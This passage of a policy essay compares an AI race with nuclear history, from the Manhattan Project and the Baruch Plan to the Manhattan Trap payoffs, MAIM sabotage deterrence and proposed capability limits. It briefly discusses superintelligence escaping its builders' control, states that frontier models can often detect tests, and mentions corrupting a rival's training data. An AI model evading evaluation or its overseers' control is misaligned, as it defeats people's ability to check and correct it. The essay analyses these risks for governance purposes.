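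They use military planning to explain how a threshold can arise. A supply route might look attractive for the next five decisions but lead to disaster at the sixth. A planner that can reliably look at most five decisions ahead will choose that route, so increasing its range from three decisions to four makes no difference, but increasing it from five to six lets it avoid the disaster. The side that sees further could also set such traps on purpose.

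If the stronger country's gains are gradual, the weaker one can live with being behind and would be worse off starting a war. If the gains are abrupt, the weaker country may fear that waiting will leave it defenceless.

| What to find out | Result that favours Ding and Horowitz | Result that favours Bostrom and Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|
| What ten times the compute adds | A steady, modest improvement | New abilities that smaller projects lack |
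| Which fields improve | A few at a time | Most of them together |
| How long a new design takes to reach the armed forces | Years | Weeks or months |
| What a lag of several months means | Slightly weaker AI | Much weaker AI |
| What countermeasures cost | Less than the new weapon | More than the new weapon |

Progress on broad measures of ability, such as Epoch AI's index, appears gradual so far, and followers have stayed months behind the leaders instead of falling out of the race. Pruet and colleagues also observe that frontier models have tended to improve in mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. If that continues, whoever passes one important threshold first will probably pass many others first, which would support Bostrom's and Aschenbrenner's arguments.

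An index that rises smoothly could still hide a sudden military change, because a planner that looks six decisions ahead may score only slightly higher than one that looks five, even if that difference is enough to win. A country's total computing power may also be a poor guide to its position in a crisis. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how long a government would need to redirect the country's computers to a national purpose. A country with more chips could be at a disadvantage for weeks if those chips belonged to many companies and its rival had already connected its own chips to its armed forces.

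They also describe an intermediate case, "spiky AI", which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas and ordinary in others. This case best fits the evidence from 2026, when AI made sudden advances in mathematics and found weaknesses in cryptography but had much less effect on physical technologies. A secret lead in cryptography can also disappear without theft. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s and kept it secret, but American academics invented it independently within a few years.

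## Racing, restraint and the lessons of 1939 to 1949

A government has to decide whether to race for a new technology long before it knows how much power winning would bring. It also has to guess whether its rival is racing. The scientists who pressed for the Manhattan Project guessed wrongly that Germany was racing to build a bomb, and the project continued after its leaders learned that Germany was not.

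### The German bomb

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. German chemists had discovered fission, the country had just seized Czechoslovakia's uranium mines, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, had chosen to stay in Germany. The German army began its own uranium research that year.

By early 1942, however, the army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. In June Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister. The physicists told Speer to expect nothing usable for three or four years, and he needed the metal and workers for other weapons, so he let them continue only on a small scale. They worked mostly on a reactor, which never sustained a chain reaction. Roosevelt approved the budget for full-scale American plants that same month, so the American crash programme began in earnest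 just as Germany, the rival the Americans feared, gave up on building a bomb.

In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg and found a German physicist's papers, which gave the Allies their first firm evidence that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left around the end of that year because he had heard that Germany had given up trying to build one. He was the only scientist to leave for that reason, and officials made him keep his reason from his colleagues.

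Rotblat later wrote that most of those who stayed wanted to see whether the theory was right. Others hoped that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. By then the government had also spent most of the project's $2 billion, and if it had stopped, it would have had to explain to Congress why it had nothing to show for the money.

Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, finds reasons of this kind in Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb and considers them eerily similar to what AI developers say today. He concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will almost certainly build it. One case can't support so strong a conclusion, but the winter of 1944 shows that a project can continue after the reason for starting it is gone.

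### Mistaken races

The United States made a similar mistake about missiles. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, a committee advising President Eisenhower warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead. Intelligence officials expected them to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, worked seventy-hour weeks on how to deter such an attack. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at one site, against about forty American ones. Ellsberg later wrote that the fear had been as unfounded as the earlier fear of a German bomb.

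Soviet leaders made this mistake too. The United States had already ended its biological weapons programme when they signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. They assumed that the United States would cheat, and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

In each case, one side hurried to build a dangerous weapon because it wrongly believed the other was doing the same. The lesson for AI is to find out whether a rival has a crash programme before starting one in response. Rushing to build AGI because of a mistaken belief about a rival would leave less time to make it safe and might provoke the race its supporters feared.

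But governments also underestimate their rivals, as the CIA did when it expected the first Soviet bomb nearly four years later than it came. And Szilard could not have known in 1939 what Speer would decide in 1942. The more avoidable failure came in 1944, when the evidence was available and almost nobody acted on it.

### Is China racing?

China's best AI models trail the American ones by months, whereas Germany in 1942 had little more than a nuclear research programme. China's aims are less clear, because a country can compete hard in AI without racing to build superintelligence or expecting to dominate the world with it.

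Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung doubt that China is racing in that stronger sense in their paper *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They observe that China has not imposed the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race, and that its leaders do not talk publicly as if they meant to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies do much of the lobbying and benefit if Washington believes the story.

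Among Chinese companies, DeepSeek says that it aims for AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to superintelligence in 2025. But a company's ambition is weaker evidence than a state programme would be, and a state programme would be hard to hide. It would have to concentrate a large share of China's scarce chips in a few places, where satellites would probably spot them. Chinese developers also still publish their models' weights, whereas American physicists stopped publishing during the war. If the developers stopped too, or if the government took chips away from paying customers, that would be a reason to reconsider.

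The evidence so far is consistent with China trying to keep up and to use AI widely, but it doesn't rule out a secret decision to do more. Rendall and his co-authors also warn that American talk of a race could push China into one.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing would be self-defeating if its advocates are right about what superintelligence would do. They take two assumptions from those advocates without defending either. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, which requires a sudden jump in ability and a way around nuclear deterrence. The second is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

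Three dangers follow from these assumptions.

1. **War.** If a finished American project could disarm China, the Chinese government has reason to attack it before it is finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike that it hopes will not lead to nuclear war. The United States could avoid this only if China did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or expected to win. If China did not understand the stakes, there would be no race to win. A project this large would be very hard to hide. And if China expected to win, the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

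2. **Loss of control.** A system able to defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. A decisive advantage also requires AI to improve so fast that rivals cannot respond, and the developers would have just as little time to respond if something went wrong.

3. **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies. A project meant to protect democracy could make a coup much easier.

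Katzke and Futerman then ask whether countries could avoid the race. Many people think of arms races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They think this one is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. Their example scores the outcomes for one country like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
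|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when 10p is greater than 1 + p, or when p is above 1/9. The country needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back, so inspections could be far from perfect.

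But the scores are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If falling behind alone means losing the country's independence, a government that cares most about survival might score it at −20 instead of 0. It would then need about 72% confidence. If leaders think they could control superintelligence and would score winning alone above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust is enough. So the disagreement is mostly about whether winning alone would be good for the winner. Katzke and Futerman's three dangers are reasons to think it would not be, but leaders have to believe that too.

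Another of their examples shows how much it matters to have good intelligence about a rival. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance that building superintelligence ends in disaster. They also see a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't, and they regard that outcome as equally bad. They will build it. If good evidence lowered their estimate for China to 5%, they would do better to stop.

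The argument also applies only to people who accept its assumptions. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually, as Ding and Horowitz do, has no reason to sprint but can still want better chips, better models and faster adoption.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also identify three risks in a race: losing it, starting a war and losing control of the AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a threatened country would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over work that looks harmless. But they think AI could cause a war less directly. A country that is falling behind might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. Two governments might each overestimate their own strength, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. Taiwan also makes much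 of the world's supply of advanced chips, and a crisis there would be dangerous anyway.

### The case for racing, or at least for speed

Aschenbrenner accepts that superintelligence could be disastrous, and thinks the danger is a reason for democracies to build it first if someone is going to build it regardless. A dictatorship with superintelligence could watch and manipulate its people so thoroughly that nobody could ever remove it. A democracy that got there first, and used part of its lead to work on safety, could negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

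A mathematical model in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz's review of the field, partly supports him. In the model, races between closely matched rivals are particularly dangerous, so a comfortable lead should help. But spending on safety can increase the risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

Aschenbrenner's plan is weakest in its final stage. As Rendall and colleagues point out, he seems to assume that China would let the United States finish and then either accept American terms or be fairly easy to disarm. He also assumes that the American government would use its lead to work on safety, but the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little interest in safety rules.

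The political scientist Sarah Kreps gives a different reason for speed. In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. Similar uncertainty contributed to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Reaching AGI sooner would shorten the dangerous period and leave governments fewer chances to miscalculate. She also thinks that AGI, once it exists, could help governments predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

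Kreps's argument depends on developers being fairly open about their test results and how much compute they use. A race gives them reasons to hide both, and she concedes that a country that reveals its progress could lose out to one that doesn't. Greater clarity doesn't always calm a crisis. In October 1961 an American official announced that the United States was far ahead in nuclear forces. Soviet leaders found the speech humiliating, and the Cuban missile crisis came a year later.

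Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that speed itself is the danger. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated in its safety policy that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor did so. Outside testing of new models had also shrunk from many months in some cases to a few weeks or days.

#### Against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject Katzke and Futerman's remedy altogether. In 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Dodge and Hochberg think it did so because it is behind and expects Americans to obey an agreement that it could ignore. They compare such a breach with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet cheating during the Cold War.

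They also think that inspectors would have nothing to count. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning, help with a fraud at noon and design proteins in the evening, and the hardware looks the same throughout. They would rather deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud computing, which they think could work for five to ten years, and move as fast as possible in the meantime. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote most of their section on the current state of AI.)

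The Soviet biological weapons programme is a good example of the cheating Dodge and Hochberg fear, but the treaty it violated had no inspections. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles did, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. Dodge and Hochberg's own plan also requires officials to track chips, including those already abroad. If officials can do that, counting chips for a treaty can't be hopeless. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that export controls require a government to watch only its own companies and allies, whereas a treaty requires it to check chips inside China.

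### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang predict that rivals will sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, and that the threat of sabotage will make everyone hold back. They expect this deterrent, rather than trust or a treaty, to prevent a race. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

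A country would begin by spying on its rival's project. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, as the Stuxnet virus damaged Iran's centrifuges. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the cooling or the power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. The rival couldn't easily protect itself by building underground, because that would take three to five times as long and wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

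Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the arrangement already exists but needs care to stay stable. They recommend that governments state in advance which actions would lead to which responses, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want governments to build large data centres far from cities, and to let rivals inspect them so that nobody sabotages a chatbot by mistake. Inspectors might use AI that reads a project's code on site and reports only whether it obeys the rules.

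The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a government has to sabotage a rival's project before it produces superintelligence, relying on evidence from spies that might be wrong. If the government waits too long, the AI may already be improving itself, but if it acts too early, it has attacked a nuclear-armed country over ordinary research. An unclear limit is also a weak deterrent, because each side can convince itself that its latest model is still acceptable.

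Sabotage may also fail. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough. The developer may have copies of the weights elsewhere, and as training gets more efficient, a dangerous project will need fewer and less conspicuous buildings. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Kreps, points out that retaliation for secret attacks is hard to threaten, because the victim may not know whom to blame.

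In February 1943 Norwegian commandos wrecked the plant that supplied heavy water to the German physicists. A year later saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water, killing 14 Norwegians. The sabotage worked, but the countries involved were already at war, and it slowed a programme that Speer had already decided to keep small. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme but decided against it, even though China had no bomb yet.

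### Keeping options open

In 2026 RAND proposed that the United States not yet commit to any of these strategies, a plan it calls "Freedom of Action". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises the plan in his newsletter, *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026).

RAND considers seven strategies:

- lead in AI and suppress everyone else's programmes
- develop superintelligence together with China and others
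- prepare through voluntary commitments and informal coordination
- negotiate a global halt that inspectors can verify
- halt American development and destroy foreign programmes if necessary
- accelerate and trust markets to produce safety
- build hardened settlements where some people could survive if all else fails

The right choice depends on five things that nobody yet knows.

| Question | If yes | If no |
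|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to being too dangerous? | Buy time and build defences | The case for speed gets stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist? | Building it becomes more attractive | Restrain or suppress it |
| Can countries agree to hold back? | Cooperation becomes possible | Restraint requires coercion |
| Can one country gain a decisive advantage? | Acting alone may make sense | Nobody can dictate terms to the world |
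| Can controls stop a rival's programme? | Deterrence becomes possible | Rivals can press on regardless |

RAND would therefore spend money now on work that would help if any of several answers turned out to be right, such as safety research, ways to verify an agreement, emergency plans and better information about foreign AI. Clark thinks American policy now mostly aims to accelerate AI, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

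This is sensible advice for a government that doesn't know which of these situations it is in, and better information about rivals would have helped in 1942 and 1957. But some options get weaker with time. A global halt relies on counting large data centres, and the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling, so a government that waits until it is sure may no longer be able to stop.

### Would the atmosphere catch fire?

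In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist who later led work on the hydrogen bomb, suggested that an atomic explosion might make the nitrogen in the air fuse and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who became head of theoretical physics at Los Alamos, soon concluded that this could not happen. The fire could spread only if fusing nitrogen released energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. Nobody had measured the speed of that reaction at such temperatures, so the physicists assumed the fastest possible rate and found that the air would still lose energy faster than it gained it.

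Accounts differ on how settled this was by the Trinity test. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* quotes an interview in which Bethe agreed that he had been completely certain. Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that the calculations came only after the test, and that by one account Enrico Fermi had put the risk as high as 10%. The disagreement may arise because the best-known report on the question dates from August 1946, although the work behind it began in 1942.

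Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, later recalled that he would have accepted a risk of at most three in a million that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. *Superintelligence Strategy* contrasts this with AI, where fear of losing a race could lead officials to tolerate a risk of 10% or more. Compton's number was less exact than it sounds, because the physicists had calculated a safety margin rather than a probability. The remaining risk was that they had made a mistake, as bomb designers sometimes did. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would react.

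The project also took risks that seem astonishing now. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* describes how Fermi's team built the first reactor under the stands of a university sports ground in the middle of Chicago. But Fermi knew that a small share of fission neutrons appear seconds late, which slows the reaction enough for people to control it with rods, and he could predict how the reactor would behave as his team added each layer.

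AI developers have no comparable theory. They can estimate roughly how well a larger model will predict text, but they have no equation that predicts what goals it will have or whether it will follow instructions in situations that weren't in its training. They have to test it, and frontier models can often detect tests. The closest equivalent to the nitrogen calculation is the argument that a model can't cause a catastrophe because it isn't capable enough, which Brundage calls an inability argument. The atmosphere is as hard to ignite now as it was in 1942, but models become more capable every few months, so developers have to make their argument again each time, and eventually it will be false.

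Gibbons also considers who decides whether to use a nuclear weapon or release an AI model. Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to strike first, but the head of an American AI company can release a model without the government's consent. Gibbons argues that the government needs more time and space to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, and a crash programme would give it less.

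### From the Baruch Plan to a limit on AI

In March 1946, a committee led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. No country would have to guess what a neighbour's enrichment plant was for, because having one would break the rules.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added penalties that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. In December a UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviets, and it went no further.

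Sophia Hatz's review collects several explanations for the failure of the Baruch Plan, including growing hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union, American secrecy and domestic politics, and reluctance to give up sovereignty. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. That was a reasonable reading, because American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb after other countries had agreed not to learn how. It's also possible that Stalin wouldn't have accepted any terms, and the first Soviet reactor started up less than a week before the vote on the plan.

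The same study contrasts this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the superpowers supported once each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. If an AI agreement froze today's shares of computing power, China would probably see it much as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan.

An agreement also needs something to count. Chips are the obvious choice, and one study in the review argues that verifying them could be no harder than some of the verification that worked for nuclear weapons, provided governments develop the methods in advance. But chips don't give off radiation, so hidden ones are harder to detect than uranium. Limits on chips, like the one in the November export rule, also go out of date. And counting chips can't undo the release of a model's weights.

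#### A limit on the score

A limit on capability itself would avoid some of these problems. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their models may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the limits would change over time and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

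OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The geometric mean of these probabilities is the square root of 1/2 × 1/8, or 1/4, and the perplexity is 1 divided by that, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can calculate perplexity with little computation, and a limit based on it wouldn't go out of date when training became more efficient.

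Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan published his company's own figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a company could obey the limit and still build a far more dangerous model.

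Kaplan's objection is serious for any limit based on a single score. An inspector who weighs uranium is measuring something a bomb needs, but a model can gain its abilities in another way, without a good perplexity score. Combined limits on scores, chips and training methods would be harder to evade but also harder to agree on. Another problem is that the proposal is for companies, and a limit that only American companies accepted would do little to reassure a government that feared China.

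### What an imperfect comparison can teach

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics often object that the two technologies are too different, since AI is software, private companies build it, and nearly every industry can use it. She replies that many of the studies don't depend on the technologies being alike.

Some studies borrow concepts from nuclear history. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang started from mutual assured destruction, and working out how AI differs from nuclear weapons made it easier to say what could go wrong with their idea. Other studies look for mistakes to avoid, such as offering a deal that would make one side's lead permanent. The comparison is also useful when it shows that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Many studies conclude this about an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, because its inspectors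 would have to follow software that changes faster than the agency could write rules. The history also makes bold proposals easier to discuss. In 1946 the American government formally offered to hand the most powerful weapon in the world to an international body, so a similar proposal for AI is at least not absurd.

The historian Adam Tooze is more suspicious, arguing in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that people frightened by the present reach for stories that turned out well enough. Someone who compares AI with the nuclear arms race already knows that the superpowers managed it and that the West won the Cold War, which makes the comparison more comforting than the evidence justifies. The criticism applies most to anyone who infers that the world will muddle through again, and less to studies of failures such as the Baruch Plan.

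Hatz's review acknowledges that there has been only one nuclear age, so nobody can test what would have happened if Rotblat's colleagues had left the Manhattan Project with him. Earlier studies mostly covered the years when the bomb was still an idea, while newer ones focus more on treaties, inspectors and the regulation of power stations. AI also changes quickly, so the most useful comparison may change again before researchers finish studying it.
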